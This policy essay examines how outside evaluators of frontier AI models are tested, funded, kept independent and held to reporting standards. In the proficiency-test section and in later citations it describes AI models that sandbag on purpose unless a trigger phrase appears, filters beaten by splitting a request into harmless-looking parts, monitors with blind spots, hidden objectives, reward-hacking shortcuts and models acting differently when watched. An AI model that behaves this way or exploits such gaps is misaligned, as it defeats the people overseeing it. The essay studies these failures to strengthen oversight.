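where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value, and σ is the spread that the organiser allows. A score between −2 and 2 is usually acceptable, while one beyond 3 in either direction means something has gone wrong. If the water contains 10 units of lead and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 has a problem, however good its paperwork.

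Some tests also penalise dangerous mistakes more heavily. In the United States, people who read cervical smears must take a yearly test, usually of ten slides, and score at least 90%. Someone who marks a cancerous slide as normal loses extra points and fails, even if the other nine answers are correct.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

The equivalent for AI would be a model with planted faults. Kaur recommends a simple version of this, trying out a red team on a model known to have the dangerous ability. A fuller test might use open-weight models, so that no developer has to cooperate, with facts about an invented virus standing in for the dangerous knowledge.

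| Planted fault | Skill it tests |
|---|---|
| The model answers laboratory questions badly on purpose unless the prompt contains a certain phrase | Elicitation |
| The filter blocks a dangerous request but allows it in five harmless-looking parts | Red teaming |
| The search tool silently fails in a third of runs | Reading logs |
| The model saw the test questions in training | Checking validity |
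| The monitor skips one kind of agent activity | Security |

Suppose the organisers prepare 20 versions of a model, ten with one fault each and ten without any. A team passes if it finds at least eight of the faults and raises at most two false alarms. Without the clean versions, a team could pass by reporting a fault every time.

A team that guessed at random would pass about 0.3% of the time. A strong team, which finds 90% of such faults and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, would pass 92% of the time. A mediocre team, which finds 60% of the faults with the same false alarm rate, would still pass about 17% of the time. Requiring teams to pass two separate rounds would cut the mediocre team's chance to about 3% and the strong team's to 84%.

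The results would also supply the success rates that Kaur's method for weighing a clean report requires. If a team finds a share *d* of faults and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean models, its failure to find anything divides the odds that a fault exists by

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

For the strong team this is 9.5, and for the mediocre one about 2.4, so a report of "we found nothing" is about four times as strong as evidence when it comes from the strong team. With only ten faults, though, the estimate of *d* is rough. A team that found nine could have a true detection rate as low as about 56%.

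*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a small experiment similar to a proficiency test for evaluators. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A proficiency test would therefore have to give every team the same access, and a pass should qualify a team only for evaluations where it has at least that much access.

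Some faults may be too hard for any evaluator to find. In December 2025, an AI Security Institute exercise found no dependable way to catch models that deliberately underperform, and methods that relied only on a model's answers were largely ineffective. Failing every evaluator for missing such a fault would be pointless, but dropping it from the test and forgetting about it would be worse, because a regulator needs to know which claims no evaluator can currently check.

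Passing would show that a team can find certain kinds of fault, with certain access, at a certain date. Real faults may be subtler than planted ones, or of a kind the organisers never thought of. Teams might also send their best people and work harder than usual because they know they're being tested, just as models can behave differently when they know they're being evaluated. Organisers could reduce this problem by secretly including a faulty model in an evaluator's ordinary work, with the developer's help.

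The test also wouldn't settle disputes about which threat matters. The two evaluators who reached opposite findings in 2025 might both pass easily, since they disagreed about whether a novice lacks laboratory skill or knowledge. For such judgements, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having a second auditor repeat the audit with equivalent access, and measuring how often auditors given the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Repeating the audit can expose carelessness and one auditor's idiosyncrasies, but two auditors with the same training may make the same mistake.

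### How many evaluators there are

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes the supply of outside evaluators as at a relatively early stage, with few organisations. The best figures for 2026 come from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which identified who carried out 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers did 68% themselves, leaving about 166 done by outside organisations, or a little over two per system card. The same outside organisations appear repeatedly across developers.

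Those few organisations are also short of time. Some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release, often through a single connection shared with other testers, with limits on how much they can use it. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An excellent team with three days may miss faults that an average team would find in a month, so a regulator that checks an evaluator's skill should also check how much time the evaluator had.

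Yet the field seems to be short of dozens of rare specialists rather than thousands of auditors. Suppose seven companies each have three major releases a year, and a team of four spends 20 business days on each of three risks per release. That comes to 5,040 person-days a year, or about 23 people working full time. Preparation and reporting might double the figure, and laboratory trials and permanent placements inside companies would add to it.

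### Strict or loose entry

Like the other trade groups that opposed AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance thought AI auditing was too immature, partly because the field lacked resources. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, replied in effect that people will retrain once there is a market for the work. Both are probably right, the Alliance about the near term and Oakland Privacy about the longer term. A cybersecurity firm can learn to test AI monitoring within a year or two, but becoming an experienced virologist takes longer.

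Loose rules don't help clients identify competent evaluators. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell from the outside which firms can do the work. Clients therefore tend to call one of a handful of well-known names. If the state adds a register that anyone can join by filing a description, a weak firm will get a registration number, which AB 1405 requires it to put in its advertising, and many customers will overlook the disclaimer that the state isn't endorsing anyone.

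Strict rules about who qualifies can lead to less outside evaluation. In Europe, a company can go ahead without an outside evaluator if its search for an "adequately qualified" one fails, and the stricter the standard, the more often searches will fail. The European think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search, so that new evaluators could count on having work. The Code adopted much of this, but mentions the 20-day call only as an example of a sufficient search. The think tank also wanted a clear accreditation scheme, which would make it harder for a company to dismiss a capable evaluator as unqualified.

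Experience requirements have a similar problem. Developers decide who gets access to unreleased models, so a rule that requires years of experience evaluating frontier models would let them decide who can qualify.

Cost could also limit who evaluates. California's agency estimated that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate is for an earlier version of the bill, but the enacted law also lets the agency set fees high enough to recover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split $5 million a year, each would pay $100,000. A global accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might otherwise spend it on a researcher. Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require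 buying details of unpatched software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million.

Large audit firms can afford the fees and paperwork, and they know how to check records and take responsibility for a signed opinion. They would be a good choice to lead an Illinois audit. But if fees and paperwork determine who can enter the field, the small groups that are best at breaking safeguards may become subcontractors to these firms or leave.

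A proficiency test would be fairer to small groups than a list of credentials, provided the organiser pays for the computing power. Five people with no accounting licence or PhD could pass it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic accreditation with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity or cybersecurity, and would let people without accreditation do limited technical work on an audit. The state could tie each endorsement to a practical test and let newcomers work under a qualified lead until they pass. Academic researchers, a large pool of talent that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes drawing on, could then join an audit without leaving their jobs to found a firm.

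## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they assess

An evaluator able to find a fault may still decide not to write about it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI when it assessed the risks from their internal AI agents in early 2026, but it disclosed that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the exercise. It let any company drop out silently partway through, had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

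Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary editing, and METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which of the missing claims were weak and which were only awkward. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face hack, had a related worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledge that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they also stand by their findings.

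According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assemblymember behind the auditor register, hears similar comments from other evaluators in private, such as "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". The pressure that evaluators describe affects tone, omissions and redactions, but does not amount to falsifying results.

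### Five channels of influence

A developer can influence an evaluator by choosing who does the evaluation, paying for it, controlling access, editing the report, or offering the evaluator's staff jobs afterwards. Preventing one of these still leaves the others. METR, for example, refuses money from companies, but they put pressure on it through access instead.

**Selection.** In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the team and can choose which staff they interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

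Credit ratings show the risk of letting companies choose their own assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated the bonds, and could go to another agency if they expected a bad rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models were also bad, so shopping for ratings doesn't explain all of the downgrades.

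According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks to be paid fair market value for its work, never accepts pay that depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

Banning pay that depends on the outcome is necessary but doesn't achieve much. Suppose a client pays an evaluator $2 million a year and would normally stay for another four years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator $3.2 million in revenue on average, even though its pay isn't contractually tied to the result.

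An evaluator's other business with a company can threaten its independence more than the evaluation fee does. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that missed the fraud at the energy company Enron, earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator belongs to Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. The companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't address this, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Goodfire has a different conflict because its agreement with OpenAI includes helping to debug and improve OpenAI's models. If Goodfire later assesses those models, it will partly be assessing its own work.

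A rule could bar evaluators from doing other work for the developers they assess. This would exclude some large firms and stop small ones from selling the tools that keep them in business.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days but had access for four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power".

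A legal right of access would remove much of that power, but it would also require a developer to show trade secrets to people it might not have invited.

Two people told Reuters, in a story published by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text.

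Anthropic's distinction is understandable, because a new firm may not know what information is sensitive. But a new firm also has the least reputation to make its report credible, and readers will trust the report even less if the company being assessed approved it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a better rule, under which the evaluator keeps editorial control and the developer has a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator then states whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Evaluators and developers will still disagree about what to redact, because a detail about how a model was trained can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk.

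Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. METR disclosed in one report that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. Banning all such ties would leave very few evaluators.

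### What the independence rules cover

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on payment. California's SB 813 lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the results. The state must also consider whether an IVO is free of operational or management dependence on that company. It isn't obvious whether "operational dependence" includes an evaluator that takes no fee but can't work without the company's models and free computing credits. If it does, almost no evaluator qualifies, but otherwise the clause wouldn't cover the dependence that evaluators complain about. The agency writing the criteria should settle this explicitly.

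The Illinois General Assembly went further by barring a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from tying the auditor's pay to the results. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so lawyers may argue over whether it covers free credits or a commercial partnership like Accenture's. An individual auditor's conflicts don't disqualify the firm, but the audit report must list them.

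Illinois also gives auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. This is probably its best protection for independence, because auditors don't have to please the developer to get access. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

The US made its rules for financial auditors stricter because of Enron. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent board members, rather than the executives who prepare the accounts, hires and oversees a public company's auditor. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit must rotate off after five years.

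| Channel | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | US financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer, if it wants an IVO at all | Developer | Independent board members |
| Payment | Market rates, not tied to results | Not tied to results, and no financial interest either way | Not tied to results, and little other work allowed |
| Access | No right to it | Everything reasonably necessary | Auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion without it |
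| Editing | Evaluator must be free from the company's control in reaching conclusions | Auditor signs the report; developer can redact for listed reasons | Company officers can't coerce or mislead the auditor |
| Next job | No specific rule | No specific rule | One-year wait for top executive and finance jobs |

Under these financial rules, the client still pays the auditor. A public board, funded by compulsory fees from companies, therefore inspects the audit firms. Its findings show that formal independence doesn't guarantee careful work. In 46% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately review riskier ones.

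In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, published an open letter calling on developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety employees. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and would disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. The letter covers access and editing much better than SB 813 does, but developers don't have to comply with it.

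### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a licensed auditor to measure their emissions and report to its pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They selected about half at random for a new system with four changes:

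- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, above the usual price.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

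Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within a pollution limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This reduction was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters.

The researchers made the changes together, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed. A legislature that adopted only pooled payment shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

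### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had licensed its auditors, but most of them still reported what their clients wanted, so California shouldn't expect a licence to keep an independent verification organization (IVO) honest either. Encouragingly, the same firms behaved better under better incentives, so a state may not have to find more virtuous evaluators.

Back-checks would work for any part of an AI evaluation that has a checkable answer. A second team could rerun a filter test, regrade some of the answers, or count how much agent activity a monitor covers. If the team rechecked a random 20% of findings, there would be an 89% chance of it rechecking at least one of ten findings that an evaluator had skewed. But if the evaluator skewed only the most important finding, there would be an 80% chance that it would not be rechecked, so the second team should always recheck the findings that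 the safety case depends on most.

An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but no instrument can measure expected deaths from a future pandemic. Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would therefore be risky on the biggest questions, because they would really be paid for agreeing with whoever checked their answers.

The experiment also covered hundreds of plants, while California's law covers only a handful of developers. With so few developers, a state would struggle to tell a lenient evaluator from one that happened to assess the safer companies.

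The pressure on AI evaluators is also different. Gujarat's auditors competed on price, and some charged so little that they can hardly have done the measurements. Many AI evaluators are non-profits whose staff care a great deal about safety. That should make them harder to influence with money, but it can make the threat of losing access more effective, because they may believe that a softer report now will let them prevent something worse later.

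Finally, Gujarat's plants had a reason to cut pollution once auditors reported their readings honestly, because the pollution board could shut them down. Under the American state laws, an honest finding that a developer's safeguards are weak may have no legal consequence.

### Paying from a common pool

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

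Testing major releases would take about 23 full-time people, who would cost about $12 million a year at $500,000 each. Even with the added cost of preparation, laboratory trials and computing, a handful of contributions should be enough.

The bigger difficulty is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene it, but the forum's members are the companies being assessed. If contributions are voluntary, a company can also threaten to leave. A compulsory levy, like the one that pays for inspections of audit firms, would remove that threat.

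Donations are the main alternative. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This makes METR financially independent, but smaller groups can't count on similar donations. METR's experience also shows that a well-funded evaluator can still worry about whether companies will give it access again.

### Assignment by the state

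California's November 2026 recommendations raised the possibility that the state could assign evaluators to companies. Suppose five evaluators are qualified and one is noticeably lenient. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can hire the lenient one every time. With random assignment, it gets that evaluator 20% of the time, or 25% if it can reject one candidate before the draw. More importantly, the other four evaluators no longer lose work by being strict.

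The United States came close to doing this for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would assign agencies to rate certain new bonds. The final law instead required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system.

Having the state assign evaluators has drawbacks, especially in a field this small. The state could send a team that doesn't know the company's systems, or one with a conflict of interest that nobody noticed. Developers would have less reason to trust the people reading their code. Officials could also choose an evaluator to make a particular company look bad, though random selection from a list of qualified teams would reduce that risk. The developer could object to a team for a specific security reason, but the state would decide whether to accept the objection.

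This is the strongest of the remedies if evaluators also have a legal right of access. Without that right, a developer could give an assigned evaluator a slow connection and only four days of access.

### Several evaluators at once

If two teams examine the same system, each knows that the other may report what it leaves out. This is the closest substitute for a back-check when no simple measurement exists.

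Suppose two evaluation teams each have a 30% chance of leaving out an awkward finding. If they decide independently, both will leave it out only 9% of the time. But if both are afraid of the same developer, their decisions will be correlated, and the figure could be close to 30%. The second team should have different funding from the first and a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

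Evaluators also need equal access, which OpenAI's agreements with four of them don't provide. Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, while Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, Mother Jones reports. METR's scope is narrower than it had proposed. The four may well learn more between them than one would alone, but with unequal access they will have trouble checking each other's conclusions.

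Having a second team repeat every evaluation would take up scarce specialists' time and expose more secrets, so it makes sense to reserve this for the few claims that matter most.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period stops an evaluator from negotiating a job with the company while deciding what to write about it. Such jobs are tempting because developers can pay far more than non-profits. But a long wait risks deterring good people from becoming evaluators.

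A contract that barred someone from joining a developer would probably fail in California, which voids most such agreements. The US audit rule avoids this problem by restricting the audit firm instead. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its finance chief within a year, the firm can't audit that company. For AI, the rule should cover people who led an evaluation and then take a job at the developer with responsibility for safety claims. If it covered every junior engineer, one resignation could leave a developer without its only qualified evaluator.

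People also move in the other direction, and former employees of a developer may hold shares in it that they can't yet sell. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, which is a sensible minimum. For friendships and shared offices, a rule can probably require no more than disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, already proposes that evaluators disclose potential conflicts.

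### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

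The three dispute this. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

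Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because the same message might break a confidentiality rule and help an evaluator understand a risk. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and a disclosure isn't automatically acceptable because it was made to METR. But if the company alone decides afterwards which conversations were legitimate, cautious employees will tell evaluators very little.

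California's SB 53 gives outside evaluators limited help. It protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't include outside evaluators among those recipients. An employee who answers an evaluator's routine question also may not count as reporting a danger.

A standard could require the developer and the evaluator to agree in advance on what staff may discuss. Anything an employee told a designated evaluator within those limits, through a secure channel, would count as authorised. If the developer later dismissed that employee over the conversation, it would have to show someone outside the company that the employee had gone beyond the limits. The rule would not protect someone who sent secrets to a competitor or a newspaper.

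## What reports must say, who reviews them and what legal effect they have

Regulators, judges and customers will usually know an evaluation only from its report, and even an accurate report can leave them unable to judge the result.

Suppose the company whose filter blocked 994 of 1,000 dangerous requests hires an outside team to test the filter properly. The team could describe the same work in either of these ways:

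| What a reader needs | Uninformative version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The filter is effective" | "Fewer than 1% of dangerous biology requests get past the filter, even after rewording" |
| Model version | "Version 3" | "Version 3 as released on 4 May, with web search on" |
| Access | "Extensive" | "Public interface only; we did not see the filter's code" |
| Methods | "Expert red teaming" | "40 specialists separately wrote 1,200 requests, and two people graded each answer" |
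| Elicitation effort | "Thorough" | "Up to ten rewordings per request; success was still rising at the tenth" |
| Results | "Low failure rate" | "Three of 1,200 got through (0.25%), with an upper bound of 0.65% at 95% confidence" |
| Limits | "No test is perfect" | "English only, and no tester had more than a week" |
| Conflicts | "Independent" | "The company paid us $400,000 and chose us from three candidates" |
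| Redactions | Blacked-out paragraphs | "The company removed the successful requests; our conclusion doesn't depend on them" |

A reader of the useful version can see that a more patient attacker might exceed the 0.65% success rate, because the rate was still rising when the testers stopped. The result supports a claim about people who give up after ten tries, which is narrower than the claim the company wanted. A reader of the uninformative version can't see this and can only decide whether to trust the team.

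### Existing reporting rules

Illinois's audit report instead covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Its list of the auditors' conflicts of interest is useful, and having to sign the report gives the auditor a reason to be careful. But if the audit covers only compliance, a report could meet these requirements without describing how hard anyone tried to get past a filter.

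OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is much better on testing. It says a report should specify whether the test compares models, estimates the most a model can do, or checks its safeguards. The report should also describe the tasks, the exact system, the elicitation methods, the budget, and the checks for anything that might distort the score.

These details can greatly change a result. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the score was a lower limit on the model's ability. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after METR discarded the runs in which the model had exploited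 a shortcut in the task or its scoring.

OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where evaluators can measure it. If an AI agent breaks into a test network in 2% of attempts, at $50 an attempt, a criminal would pay on average only $2,500 for each break-in, despite the low success rate.

The playbook's list of details doesn't include anything that would reveal the developer's own influence, such as who paid the evaluator, what access the developer refused or what it removed from the report. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

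Under the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an evaluator who adjusts a test to bring out more of a model's ability should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This advice on record-keeping is useful, but the guide leaves out interpretation, so it doesn't help an evaluator explain what a score means for a safety requirement.

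Outsiders can check whether a report includes the necessary details even if they can't check the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting framework for chemical and biological tests. A regulator with few technical staff could do the same and send back incomplete reports.

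### Assurance levels

Even a complete report may rely on information that the evaluator could not verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | The finding about that system is sound if the company's information is | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
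| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The finding has support beyond the company's word | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few unchecked assumptions remain | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The finding holds even if the company tried to mislead the auditor | Not yet feasible |

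If an AAL-1 audit reports "we saw no gaps in the company's monitoring", the company may still have described its monitoring inaccurately or left out a system. An auditor who reported the same finding at AAL-4 would have ruled out the possibility that the company was hiding a system.

The levels describe confidence in an audit's finding, not the safety of the model. An AAL-4 audit can establish beyond doubt that a model is dangerous, and a finding that a model is harmless can be correct even at AAL-1. A company that advertises "AAL-2" without giving the finding therefore hasn't told its customers whether the audit found the model safe.

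Giving a whole audit one level could also mislead, because an auditor might spend months on a company's monitoring and two days on its biology tests. It would be better to assign a level to each claim and have someone other than the auditor check the levels, since auditors will want their own work to look thorough. A natural choice would be the "auditor of auditors" that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, a body modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation.

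### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A large speed-up is a safety concern because dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. In November, METR published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR had deeper access than most outside evaluators, although it was examining only one question and still depended on the company for its data. METR's review therefore exceeded AAL-1 in some respects but fell far short of AAL-4.

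METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main published evidence was that an index of combined benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated they worked up to 12 times faster with the latest model. The employees had answered quickly, and a faster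 employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

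In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it "harder for others to check METR's work". He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

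The safety argument is a good reason to keep a training method out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to keep the same evidence from a regulator with secure premises. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full report.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this risk. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

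People with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached that point:

- In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) took the position that its models hadn't.
- METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, as it explained in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).
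- Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but based her view on its report and Anthropic's policy, thought the threshold had apparently been crossed.
- On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR also said that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Such an understatement wouldn't necessarily breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements, because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

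The disagreement could be honest. A doubling lies inside the confidence interval, so a legal finding would depend on who had the burden of proof.

The threshold can also be read as counting either all the acceleration or only the part due to AI. If all of it counts, the central estimate is a speed-up of 1.9. If only the part due to AI counts, the simplest calculation from the same data takes 80% of the extra 0.9, which is 0.72, and gives a speed-up of 1.72, some way short of doubling.

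The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. But METR also had reasons to think its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

A rule-maker could settle the questions about causes and the baseline in advance, but the uncertainty in the measurements would remain.

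### What outsiders can check

Anyone can plot the test scores of Anthropic's public models, but Mowshowitz points out that those scores alone don't clearly show progress speeding up. The scores of three stronger internal models make the change much clearer. Outsiders can also check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence it published. They can't properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR's analysis of what might slow progress is also redacted.

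Some of this could change when Anthropic releases the internal models, because other people can then run the same public benchmarks on them and see whether the scores fit METR's trend. A standard could also give each redaction an expiry date, since a detail that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be common knowledge by 2028. Evaluators would be more careful if they knew that people would eventually read their evidence.

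METR's earlier work also shows why outsiders need to see methods. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February edition of Anthropic's risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its wording and the lack of detail in its questions. Readers who know these particulars can consider whether the criticism is fair, which they couldn't do if they knew only that Anthropic had "consulted researchers".

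### Rules for redaction

Companies' rights over METR's reviews have varied from review to review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. A reviewer who sees both drafts can tell readers whether the redacted parts matter.

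In October 2026, Anthropic could veto a METR review altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed this and said that Anthropic had made no redactions and the reviewers had changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto makes published reviews as a whole harder to trust, because the public would never see one that a company had blocked. If a company commissioned five reviews and blocked the two worst, readers would see three favourable reports, each truthfully stating that nothing had been redacted.

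Each review should be announced when it begins, with its question and expected date, so that readers would notice if the report never appeared.

A statement about redactions should also identify who judged them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that it hadn't reviewed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. That is a fair limit on one review, but someone has to check the omissions. An official with the full text could compare each redaction with a short list of accepted reasons, such as biosecurity or trade secrets, and restore any passage removed only to avoid embarrassment.

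### What a favourable report can do in law

A report matters more to a company when the law attaches a benefit to it.

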